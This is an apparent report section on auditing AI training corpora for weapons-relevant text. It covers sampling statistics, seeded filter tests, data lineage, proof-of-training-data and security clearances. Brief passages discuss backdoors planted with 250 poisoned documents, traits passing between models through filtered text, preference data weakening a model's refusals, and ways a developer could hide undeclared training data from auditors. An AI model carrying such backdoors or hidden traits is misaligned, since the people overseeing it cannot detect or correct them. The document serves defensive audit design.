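*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) extended infini-gram to trace a model's answers back to matching passages in its training data. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of this tool on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on very short snippets, but on those longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did. Each new name broke the matching passage into short pieces that many other documents also contained.

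AI developers already search their training data for copies of test questions, since a model that has seen the answers will get an inflated score. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) collected training documents that posed the same programming problems as two well-known tests, but in different words. They then tried the methods that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Olmo team had described for removing copies. No single method removed more than 6.5% of the reworded problems. Together, the methods removed 11% for one test and less than 1% for the other.

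Some newer tools tolerate changes in wording. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) describes a search program that represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words with similar meanings. The program also allows for an extra or missing word. When the team searched a public corpus for 2,564 test questions, exact matching flagged 338 and the new tool flagged another 36. The team read all 36 and judged 29 to be real matches. But the tool compares single words, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States".

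Spiesberger and colleagues turned whole passages into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which can match passages that have similar meanings but share few words. They did this for 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its later training data, 260 gigabytes in total, in about two days on eight H100 chips. A corpus of ten trillion tokens is roughly 50 terabytes, so embedding it at the same speed per chip would take about a month on 100 chips. A large developer could easily afford that. The auditor would still need examples of hazardous text to compare the passages with, and could miss a hazard that resembled none of them.

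### What a random sample can prove

A random sample doesn't depend on examples or keywords, because the auditor reads whatever comes up, but hazardous documents are so rare that the sample may miss them. Documents in RedPajama average about 1,100 tokens, according to counts in Elazar and colleagues' paper. At about 1,000 tokens each, a corpus of ten trillion tokens would contain about ten billion documents.

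Suppose the auditor's experts read 300,000 of the corpus's ten billion documents, chosen at random, and find nothing hazardous. At a minute each, this would take about two and a half person-years. If a share *p* of the corpus is hazardous, the chance of drawing *n* harmless documents in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* that makes this chance smaller than 5%. For large samples, the highest value left is about 3 ÷ *n*, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three. Here it is 3 ÷ 300,000, or one in 100,000, so the corpus could still contain up to about 100,000 hazardous documents.

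In an experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. To show that at most 250 hazardous documents remained, the auditor would have to read 120 million documents and find no hazards, which would take about 1,000 person-years. Both calculations assume that the readers recognise every hazardous document they see. If they miss one in five, the first limit rises from 100,000 to 125,000.

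### Sampling by score

An auditor can do better by reading more of the documents that look suspicious. In this method, called stratified sampling, the auditor divides the corpus into groups, or strata, and samples each one separately.

Suppose a classifier scores all ten billion documents, and the auditor groups the ten million with the highest scores. The experts read 100,000 of these at random and find 20 hazardous documents, which suggests about 2,000 in the group, with a 95% range of roughly 1,200 to 3,100. A simple random sample of 300,000 documents from the whole corpus would have had about a 6% chance of including any of those 2,000.

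The experts then read 200,000 of the other 9.99 billion documents and find none that are hazardous. By the rule of three, that group could still contain up to 150,000 hazardous documents. The auditor has a good estimate for the suspicious documents but a looser upper limit for the whole corpus than the simple sample would have given, because only 200,000 of the 300,000 documents read came from the low-scoring group.

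Some evidence suggests that the bulk of the corpus is clean, but not enough to assume it. Spiesberger and colleagues found that 60% to 85% of the closest matches by embedding posed the same problem, while almost none of the weakest matches they checked did. But they checked only the top 0.1% of matches. In LAION-5B, most of the images on Thiel's list had an "unsafe" score above 0.95, but 92 scored lower. A few misses per thousand would be tolerable in a small group, but even a tiny rate adds up over billions of documents. The bulk may also be text that no classifier has examined. In *Deep Ignorance*, for example, no classifier examined the nine-tenths of documents that passed the keyword search.

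Dividing the corpus by source can help more. The Olmo team's collection of academic PDFs contained 108 million documents after cleaning. If experts read 300,000 of them and found nothing hazardous, the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence that the collection contains at most about 1,100 hazardous documents. The auditor would still need other evidence for the billions of ordinary web pages.

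### Seeded tests

The auditor can best reduce the uncertainty about the bulk by measuring how often the filter or classifier misses hazardous documents. In a seeded test, the auditor adds documents it knows to be hazardous to the raw data before filtering and counts how many the filter removes. If the filter removes 285 of 300, its recall on those documents is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 92% to 97%. If it removes all 300, the auditor can say that it misses less than about 1% of documents like them.

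The auditor can run the same test on its own classifier. In the example above, if 95% of the seeds scored high enough to join the suspicious group, the auditor could estimate that, besides the 2,000 hazardous documents in that group, only about 100 more were in the bulk. That would put the estimate for the whole corpus at about 2,100, whereas the sample alone was consistent with more than 150,000. Almost all of that improvement depends on the seeds being representative of the real hazardous documents.

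The documents used to test a filter often won't be representative of the ones it needs to catch. Chen and colleagues suspect this was true of their synthetic test documents. Real documents can also be unrepresentative if the auditor chose them because they were easy to find. A filter's performance on famous virology papers would be a poor guide to its performance on forum posts, and it might completely miss a scanned document full of misread words.

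The auditor should therefore use several kinds of seed and report recall separately for each. Each kind needs many documents, because a filter that caught all 20 translated papers in a test could still miss 14% of such papers. It would also help to include hazardous documents that the auditor had already found in the raw corpus by other means, such as an embedding search, since nobody wrote or selected those for the test.

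Some practical details could spoil the result. If the corpus already contains a copy of a seed, deduplication may remove the seed before it reaches the filter, and the filter would wrongly get credit for the removal. A developer could recognise the seeds if they all had the same date or an odd format. Any seeds that got past the filter would go into training unless the auditor removed them. These problems don't make the test impractical, and developers do sometimes add unusual text to a corpus on purpose, as the Apertus team did when it included a small set of documents in its training data for research on data poisoning.

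### AI models as readers

AI models can do much of the reading that people can't. The sample of 120 million documents that would take people 1,000 years to read contains 120 billion tokens, just over 1% of the corpus. Using a leading model to read the whole corpus is harder to justify, and was too expensive for Chen and colleagues.

The AI reader's error rates matter more than its speed. If it wrongly flagged one harmless document in 1,000, it would flag about 120,000 of the 120 million, which experts could check in about one person-year. If it also missed 30% of hazardous documents, and the experts found that every flag was a false alarm, the limit would rise from 250 to about 360. That is still a very good result, provided the misses are random. If the AI reader never recognised a particular kind of hazard, the auditor would have no limit for that kind.

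Spiesberger and colleagues measured error rates like these for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which they used to judge whether a training document posed the same problem as a test question. They labelled 190 pairs themselves and compared their labels with the model's. The model accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that did not match. At that rate, a model would flag 6.6 million harmless documents in the sample of 120 million, and checking them would take 55 person-years. The rate would probably be much lower on random web pages, because the labelled pairs were close matches. The team also had a stronger model recheck the pairs that Gemini accepted, and an auditor could do the same.

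The model missed at most 4% of the problem pairs that the researchers considered identical or equivalent. When the two problems only partly overlapped, it missed 16.5% of the matches on one test and 30.4% on the other. Weapons text probably includes many partial matches, such as an otherwise harmless review article with one worrying paragraph about methods.

### Agreeing on what counts

People struggle with borderline cases too. The Canadian centre had a category for images of people whose age it could not tell. When Human Rights Watch gave LAION 399 links that might reveal private information about children, LAION agreed that only some of them did, but removed them all as a precaution. Chen and colleagues suspect that harm is too subtle to define in a short set of instructions, and that a model learns it better from labelled examples, which someone still has to label.

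An auditor could have two experts judge each document separately and report how often they agree, but that figure can be misleading when hazards are rare. Suppose both experts read the same 1,000 documents and each flags 10 as hazardous, but they have only 5 flagged documents in common. They agree on 990 of the 1,000 documents, or 99%, but on only 5 of the 15 that at least one of them flagged.

The auditor should report both the number of sampled documents that both experts flagged and the number that at least one flagged, because the two counts lead to different estimates for the whole corpus. If the first count implied a total of 4,000 documents, the second would imply 12,000. A government body that had set a limit of 5,000 would need to decide in advance which count to use.

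## Tying the inspected data to the model that was trained

An auditor could correctly count every hazardous document in a corpus and still learn little about the released model, because the developer may have trained it on different data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to supply training data, gives an example of this substitution problem, in which a developer trains a model on its own private collection, continues training on the trust's data, and declares only the trust's data.

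A developer could accidentally train a model on different data from what the auditors inspected. An engineer could start a run on a copy of the corpus made a week before the filter ran, or restart a crashed run with an old list of files. British inspectors of Huawei's products faced a similar problem until they could match the source code they had read to the software on the networks (binary equivalence). Matching a model to its training data is harder because the model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading them which documents it was trained on.

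### The records an auditor would need

The developer would have to keep data lineage, a record of where each document came from, what happened to it and which training run used it. Much of this record can consist of hashes, short codes that a program calculates from files. Changing one letter of a file produces a completely different hash. At 32 bytes each, hashes for ten billion documents would take up 320 gigabytes, compared with roughly 50 terabytes for the text. An auditor could take the hashes away without taking any dangerous text.

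| Record | What the auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the source files, made on arrival | Whether anyone has changed the raw data since |
| The filter's code, classifier and threshold for each run | Whether running the filter again gives the same result |
| A log of removals, with each document's score | Whether every file went through the filter, and what it lost |
| The mixing recipe | How often the model saw each source |
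| The data order | Which text the model read between any two checkpoints |
| Checkpoints | Whether that text turns one checkpoint into the next |

A checkpoint is a copy of the model that developers already save partway through training in case a machine fails. Without the last two records, the auditor could show that a clean corpus existed but not that the developer trained the model on it.

The developer should give the auditor the hashes before learning which documents or tests the auditor will use. Otherwise, the developer could prepare a false dataset that passes. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) reports that most of the cryptographic audit schemes it examined either didn't specify when the developer learns the test data or trusted the developer's dataset or model.

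Published code is not a full record either, because the actual run may have differed from it. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), a report on training a 120-billion-parameter model, distinguishes the released code from the saved logs, checkpoints and session records that establish how the team actually produced the model. An auditor should ask for the code and these records, and check most closely the points where a run stopped and restarted.

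### What outsiders can rerun in open models

Some developers publish nearly all of these records. One of the earliest large examples is Pythia, a set of 16 models from EleutherAI and others with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) describe training every model on public text in the same order and releasing 154 checkpoints for each. They also provide a script that rebuilds the exact sequence of batches, so anyone can look up which text a model was trained on at any step. The team retrained the last 7% and 21% of some runs with altered pronouns to see how the change affected gender bias.

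The standard published dataset contains 334 billion tokens, but the models trained on about 300 billion, so some documents may never have been used. Someone who found a hazardous paper in the dataset would need the script to find out whether a model had trained on it.

Even Pythia, a careful project, seems to have a flaw in its records. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) left out the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model because of a potential mismatch between its checkpoints and the data order. Nobody had a reason to cheat, so an auditor who finds a mismatch at a commercial developer should investigate it before alleging fraud. The auditor can't vouch for the data, however, until someone explains the mismatch.

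The *Deep Ignorance* release comes closest to what a filter audit would need because it includes the filter. According to the release's model page, EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the pretraining data contains 409,935,485 documents, and the 18 models differ only in filtering and other safety measures. An outsider can run the filter on those documents, compare the share removed with the published figures, and test how a model's knowledge of biology changes across 101 pretraining and 11 midtraining checkpoints. Restarting a run exactly is harder because it requires the optimiser state (the running averages that determine the size of each adjustment to the weights), which EleutherAI said on that page it was still uploading.

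The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released its newest open models on 30 November 2026. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, small enough for researchers with modest computing resources to study. oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026) reports that the release includes the training data, the code and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. An outsider could choose two neighbouring checkpoints, train from the earlier one on the published data, and check how close the result is to the later one, though the two would rarely be identical.

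### Why honest runs give different weights

Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps four digits might add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 1,000.4 down to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8 and rounds up to 1,001.

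A GPU, the type of chip most developers train on, splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads. Different kinds of GPU split it differently, which can change the result slightly, and training repeats such sums an enormous number of times, feeding each result into the next step. Software settings can force one kind of GPU to give the same answer every time, but they don't make two kinds agree. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) notes that the resulting models can be equally accurate overall and still make very different predictions.

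Training can be repeated exactly, but doing so is demanding. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the company Gensyn trained so that anyone could replay any step and get exactly the same weights on an Nvidia GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple chip. Gensyn fixed the order of additions in every sum, made the data order depend only on a published seed and the list of files, and published a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. Training on 400 billion tokens took about four weeks on 48 H100 chips.

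One H100 would need about a day and a half to replay the 100 steps between two checkpoints, if the work divides evenly, and more than three and a half years to replay the whole run. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check a few steps each. That works for a public model, but a developer with a secret corpus would have to pay its auditor to do the checking.

The bigger burden falls on the developer, because training this way was about five times slower than with well-optimised standard software. A leading company seems unlikely to accept that for its largest model. An exact replay also covers only what happens after the data arrives. Gensyn took its text from four public collections and relied mostly on their creators' filtering, so a replay wouldn't show what those creators had removed.

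A cheaper option may be to imitate the developer's chips in software. *Hawkeye* (2026) describes a program that reproduces an Nvidia GPU's matrix multiplications bit for bit on an ordinary processor, given only the type of GPU. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the computation in training, but an exact replay would need every other operation to match too.

### Retraining segments and testing memory

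*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines "proof-of-training-data" as any procedure by which a developer can convince an auditor what data produced a model. In the paper's version, the developer hands over a transcript containing the data in order, the training code and settings, and the checkpoints. The auditor accepts small differences when checking the transcript and looks for ones too large to have an innocent explanation.

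The auditor picks a segment between two checkpoints and trains from the earlier one, *W*₀, on the declared data. The developer's record gives *W*₁ as the later checkpoint, and the auditor's own run ends at *V*. The test compares the distance between those two endpoints with the average distance that the runs travelled:

error = ‖*V* − *W*₁‖ ÷ ½(‖*V* − *W*₀‖ + ‖*W*₁ − *W*₀‖)

If both runs moved 10 units from the start and finished half a unit apart, the error would be 5%. The auditor accepts the segment if the error is below a tolerance, ε. There is no standard value for ε, but the auditor can retrain a segment several times on the declared data, measure how much those runs differ, and set ε a little above that. A very tight tolerance would lead to false accusations, while a loose one could let undeclared data go undetected.

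Retraining everything would take as much computation as the original run, so the method also includes a test that takes little computation and works on every segment. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, then partly forgets it. For each sampled passage, the auditor calculates how much better the model predicts it than comparable text the developer held back from training. This advantage should jump at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on the passage. If it doesn't, the developer may have invented the checkpoint or skipped the data.

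Choi and colleagues tried this on a 124-million-parameter model trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, and on three Pythia models. They faked some records by joining checkpoints from two different runs, which would hide whatever the second model had learned before the join. The weights jumped at that point, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the earlier data. When they blended checkpoints to smooth out such a jump, the expected pattern of memorization was missing. They could also detect a developer that had skipped as little as 5% of the data it declared.

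A dishonest developer might instead search for a clean dataset that would lead to the same final weights. To prevent this, the developer has to derive the model's random starting weights and the data order from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one character of the dataset then changes both, so the false dataset no longer fits the checkpoints.

The tests that don't involve retraining require about 1.3% of the original training computation when the auditor samples 1% of the data. Retraining 5% of the segments would add about another 5%. The auditor also needs hardware similar to the developer's. Choi and colleagues suggest the developer could rerun a chosen segment on its own machines, saving checkpoints closer together until the pieces between them are small enough for the auditor to check.

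### Small additions

For a weapons filter, the most worrying way to cheat is to train on the whole declared corpus plus some undeclared papers. The memory test can't detect this because the auditor doesn't know which papers to test, but retraining can. When Choi and colleagues added 5% undeclared computer code to one segment, both the size of the weight change and the retrained result revealed the addition. They acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected.

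Suppose a developer trains on ten trillion tokens, saves 1,000 checkpoints, and hides 5,000 virology papers of 10,000 tokens each in one segment. The papers make up 0.5% of that segment, a tenth of the share in the experiment. An auditor who retrained 20 random segments would have a 2% chance of including that segment, and even then the difference might fall within the tolerance.

The method also misses small direct edits to the weights, and a developer might hide a change by secretly lowering the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The auditor needs to see the data, code and weights, though the developer could keep them on a secure computer and hand over only hashes.

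In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) try to catch additions to the training data by recording training as it happens. Their program takes a fingerprint of the weights and data at each update and links it to the previous record, so nobody can change one entry without breaking the chain. It also replays a random sample of updates, 1% in most of their tests. On models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, this caught nearly all additions large enough to matter in known poisoning attacks, and training took at most 19% longer.

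They found the 2023 method unreliable at detecting additions. Their comparison seems to be with its statistical tests, which Choi and colleagues never claimed would detect them. Still, a record of every update is a clear improvement on checkpoints that may be billions of tokens apart.

Liu and Sharma spread their additions evenly through training, but a cheat could concentrate them in a few updates. The 5,000 papers would fit into about eleven updates of the size Gensyn mostly used. Replaying 1% of all updates would have roughly a 10% chance of including at least one of those eleven. Replaying 25% would raise the chance to about 96%, but would require far more computation.

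The practical version also assumes that the developer can't tamper with the recording program, which runs on the developer's own machines. Chips that sign a record of their work, or cryptographic proofs that reveal no data, might eventually supplement it, although Liu and Sharma think the proofs are usually too slow to be practical.

A large developer could already keep hashes of every training batch, send them to the auditor each day and let the auditor choose segments of the training run to replay. This wouldn't rule out determined fraud, but it would probably reveal training on an unfiltered copy of the corpus, since the batches would contain documents that the filter's log lists as removed.

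### Later training stages

Most of these methods concern pretraining. Developers usually then fine-tune the model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), train it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally use reinforcement learning. Each of these stages needs its own record. Ai2 publishes separate Olmo checkpoints for the main stages after pretraining, and *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists a hash for each checkpoint used in the study, which would reveal whether anyone had since replaced the file.

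These records proved useful when Goodfire investigated why *Olmo 3* had become more willing to comply with harmful requests. According to Ai2, preference training had improved the model in general but weakened its refusals. Goodfire traced part of the problem to examples in which the "better" answer complied with a harmful request and the "worse" one discouraged it. Those pairs were in the preference data, so a search for virology papers in the pretraining corpus would not have found them.

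Reinforcement learning is harder to record in advance because the model writes much of its training text during the process, so Choi and colleagues' protocol doesn't cover it. The developer would have to keep the tasks, the code that scores them and the model's attempts. If the model can browse the web during this stage, the developer should also log the pages it opens, which could include papers the filter had removed.

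### Licensed data

A supplier may have filtered licensed papers before delivering them, or may forbid the developer from showing them to anyone else. The developer should hash the files on arrival, run its own filter and negotiate permission for an auditor to search them on the developer's premises. It should also check whether it must delete the papers when the licence ends. If so, nobody could later replay the training segments that used them, so the contract would need an exception for audits.

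### Text written by an unfiltered model

Synthetic text from an older, unfiltered model can bring back hazardous knowledge, so the developer should filter it like any other source. The record should name the model that wrote each batch and link to that model's training data.

A trait may also pass from one model to another through text in which no filter could recognise it. In experiments on "subliminal learning", researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, for example, and have it write lists of numbers. They remove anything that isn't a number and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student often comes to prefer cats. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that earlier researchers got the same effect with code and written reasoning.

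There is some dispute about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. In the set-up that *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes, teacher and student also start as the same model, which often wouldn't be true when an old model writes text for a new one. The experiments transmitted a preference, liking cats, and give no reason to think that a laboratory protocol could also pass through a list of numbers.

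A Google DeepMind finding from June 2026 is closer to commercial practice. Researchers removed examples of unwanted behaviour from fine-tuning data, but the behaviour persisted. *Google DeepMind Explores Why SFT Filters Fail for LLM Safety* summarises their seven possible explanations, including subliminal learning and simple generalisation, where a model infers a behaviour from examples that don't show it directly. Earlier training is another plausible source. In a separate experiment, Google DeepMind found that most safety-related properties of its Gemini models came from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, but cautioned that this may not hold for other companies' models.

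Factual knowledge may behave differently from habits, and *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering can keep much of it out of a model. But an auditor who finds no sign of a trait in the fine-tuning data can't conclude that the model lacks it, so the auditor would also have to test the model.

### Checking the record against the model

Outsiders can sometimes detect a type of training data without seeing any records. *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale* (Tu, 2026) tested whether 22 language models could predict the next amino acid from the beginnings of 668 little-studied proteins, then repeated the test with each protein's amino acids shuffled. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on the real proteins and 9% on the shuffled ones. For the GPT, Gemini and open-weight models, the gap was less than three percentage points.

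Almost nobody has written about these proteins, so the Claude models can hardly have learned them from papers. The models also did better on larger protein families, as specialised protein models do. In a later test, they could predict 56 proteins that first became public after their training data ended, which suggests they had learned general patterns rather than memorised those entries. Tu concludes that Anthropic trained its recent models on large numbers of protein sequences.

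If a developer's lineage records listed no protein database but its model passed this test, the auditor would know to look for a missing source. A model that fails may still have been trained on some sequences and learned little from them, so the low GPT scores don't prove that OpenAI left proteins out. An auditor could run a similar test on viral proteins if a developer claimed to have removed them, but a good score might also come from patterns that viral proteins share with the ones the developer kept.

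## Who may read weapons-relevant training data

Hashes can link a corpus to a model without exposing dangerous text, but someone still has to read the documents that a filter removed or missed and decide which are hazardous. This work creates an information hazard, a risk that comes from the spread of true information.

An attacker could use the ready-made collection of rejected documents, the filter's scores, and its keyword list, which shows which terms experts find revealing. The auditor's findings could help an attacker most, because they separate real hazards from false alarms and describe what the filter tends to miss.

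Even hashes can reveal which pages a filter removed. Most training text is public, so an outsider with the same web crawl could hash every page and see which hashes disappear after filtering. The developer can prevent this by mixing a secret key into each hash and letting the auditor use the key only on the developer's premises.

### Clearance in the United States and Britain

American law is strictest about nuclear information, which it calls Restricted Data. The Energy Department's classification rules define the term in their *Introduction* on eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. It covers "all data concerning the design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as data on producing plutonium or enriched uranium and using them for energy, unless the government has declassified the information.

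A reader needs a security clearance and a work-related reason to see the particular document. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *Access permitted under "Q" or "L" access authorization*, a Q clearance covers Secret and Confidential Restricted Data, while an L clearance covers only Confidential Restricted Data. Only US citizens aged 18 or over can get a Department of Energy clearance, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *The DOE Personnel Clearance Process*, and a federal agency investigates each applicant first. The process can take many months, though the department's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* says people who hold a clearance from another agency may get one faster.

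Britain's two main levels of security clearance are Security Check (SC), for regular access to Secret material, and Developed Vetting (DV), for regular access to Top Secret material. DV includes a long personal interview. Applicants have normally lived in Britain for at least five years for SC and ten for DV. The government's vetting service has aimed to finish most SC checks within 25 working days and most DV checks within 95, but has sometimes missed both targets.

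An auditor who applied for clearance when a model was almost ready would probably get it too late. A British auditor from AISI couldn't get a Q clearance. The US and UK exchange some nuclear weapons information under a 1958 agreement, but that wouldn't automatically let a British auditor read any that turned up in an American company's corpus. Vetting also checks only people, and AISI's security incident in July 2026 involved AI agents rather than a disloyal employee.

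### Public text that becomes secret

Under American nuclear law, reading training data taken from public web pages can require a clearance. Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?* explains that Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person never saw a government document.

The main example is the government's 1979 case against the magazine *The Progressive*. The journalist Howard Morland had used interviews and public sources to write an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government argued that the article was dangerous because it presented certain ideas together for the first time, and a judge temporarily blocked publication. The government dropped the case later that year, after similar information appeared elsewhere, and the magazine printed the article.

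Current rules also allow a large number of unclassified items to be classified together because of their "selection, arrangement, or completeness", according to the text on FindLaw. A weapons filter selects and arranges documents, so the nuclear documents it rejects could be more sensitive as a set than any one of them is alone.

eCFR's *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* lists basic physics, chemistry and biology among the subjects presumed unclassified. Officials must also consider whether the information is already so widely known that classifying it would look absurd. Only the Energy Secretary or the deputy secretary can classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, and they must do so in writing. Outside nuclear subjects, a presidential order also lets officials classify compilations, as a NASA rule in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Compilation* restates.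 But the order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. It probably wouldn't cover a company's collection of rejected virology papers, but it might cover a list that a government auditor made from those papers.

One obstacle is a "no comment" rule. Under eCFR's *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)*, people with access to Restricted Data must not confirm that something in the open literature is classified or technically accurate, because a comment can do more damage than the published material itself. A cleared physicist auditing the data would break the rule by telling a developer that its filter missed a bomb design and that the design is correct. The physicist could instead report that 12 documents matched an agreed list of nuclear indicators, without saying whether any of them was classified or accurate. The Energy Department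 would need to approve that wording in advance.

Developers also have a legal reason to avoid learning what an audit would find. The penalties for communicating Restricted Data apply to people who intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe the data will be used for that. Zhang and Henderson think an open-weight model might be "born secret" if people could retrieve nuclear secrets from its weights. A developer that released a model after an audit found such secrets in its training data could hardly claim it had no reason to believe they would be used to injure the United States. An audit law should therefore protect a developer that reports a problem promptly and holds back the model.

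### The nuclear classifier

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. It had built the classifier with the Energy Department's laboratories and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for America's nuclear arsenal. The NNSA couldn't reveal its secrets, and Anthropic didn't want to reveal its users' conversations. Although the classifier sorts users' chats with Claude rather than training documents, an audit of training-data filters would face the same problem.

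The NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to see whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). After a year of testing, the agency gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying questions from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level Anthropic's staff could read.

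Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. To test it, the company used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels, then Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the process.

| Party | What it saw | What stayed hidden |
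|---|---|---|
| NNSA | Claude's answers in a secure setting, the artificial prompts and their scores | Users' conversations |
| Anthropic | The indicators and example prompts | The classified knowledge behind them |
| The public | A few accuracy figures | The indicators and the test set |

The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. About 73% of the test prompts must therefore have concerned weapons, so a set of about 300 would have contained only about 80 harmless ones. With no false alarms among 80 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4%, which would be a lot in ordinary traffic.

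Real conversations were harder to classify. Anthropic ran the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic, and it wrongly flagged some chats about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly classed them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, though the testers had written the prompts to be worrying.

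The same method could produce a test for a training-data filter. The NNSA could supply indicators for documents, and the developer could invent documents for the agency to label. But Chen and colleagues' filter for Anthropic shows how misleading invented documents can be, so cleared experts should also label a sample of real ones, somewhere secure. In June 2026 the NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system for Secret Restricted Data, built with Amazon Web Services. It might be suitable, but the agency has not announced any plan to use it for audits.

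Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, considers the classifier security theatre. She argues in Gault's (2025) article *Anthropic Has a Plan* that a model is only as good as its training data, so a classifier protects nothing if Claude never learned any nuclear secrets. This is a fair challenge to a chat filter, and an audit of the corpus could help answer it. But the *Progressive* case suggests that a corpus without any secret documents might still contain the information needed to piece one together.

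The partnership also shows how easily politics can interrupt this kind of work. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. By March the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). In September Anthropic lost a legal challenge to the Pentagon's labeling it a supply-chain risk (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). The Energy Department does not appear to have announced what happened to the nuclear project. If only one agency can clear the auditors, a dispute between the government and the developer could end the audit.

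### Tiers for pathogen data

Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data. Most hazardous virology is in published papers that anyone can read, so auditors would not need a clearance to read it, and requiring one would not keep it secret. The aim of limiting access to the training data is to avoid giving an attacker a sorted collection of this material.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes controls that fall between open publication and state secrecy. The paper divides biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from it.

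| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main access control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which is most of biology | None, or optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and limits on downloads |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics behave | Accredited users with hardware keys |
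| 3 | How viruses that infect humans spread and cause disease | Approval for each use, in a secure research environment |
| 4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses worse than known natural strains | Screening in advance, in a secure research environment |

An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Researchers would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal to a neutral body. Bloomfield and colleagues want the deadline and appeal process because scientists have waited months for genetic data, sometimes without a clear explanation or a practical way to appeal. They would also lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

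The proposal covers only newly created data, so it would not restrict the virology papers already in a training corpus. It is also designed mainly for gene sequences and laboratory measurements, not prose. The team assumes that a model needs detailed experimental data to gain the most worrying abilities, but acknowledges that some models have used sequences alone to predict how well viruses survive and spread.

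Auditors could still use the levels to describe their findings publicly, for example by reporting that 40 documents remained at level 4 without naming a virus or a method. The definitions would have to become more precise before then. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise older American rules for asking scientists what they "reasonably anticipated", but define their own levels with the same phrase. They want the board to replace that phrase with specific virus families, data types and quantities. The detailed version might have to be confidential if attackers could use it to learn where to look.

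### How chemical weapons inspectors protect company secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows how inspectors can look for weapons at a commercial site without learning everything about the business. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and have visited chemical plants thousands of times. The convention's confidentiality annex limits what they may collect and share. They sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave the OPCW, and a special commission handles disputes over leaks.

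The convention also lets one country demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another. No country is known to have done this, but the rules for "managed access" during such an inspection are unusually specific. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may let the inspectors enter only a certain number of buildings, which they choose at random. It may also limit chemical analysis to testing samples for substances on the convention's lists or their breakdown products. If the host restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it isn't hiding a violation.

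An AI developer could similarly mask its mixing recipe and users' chats, let the auditor choose sources at random, and run a classifier that reports only hazardous biology. The duty to offer other evidence would be especially useful if, for example, a supplier's contract barred the auditor from reading some licensed papers. The developer could then run the auditor's seeded documents through the same filter it used on those papers.

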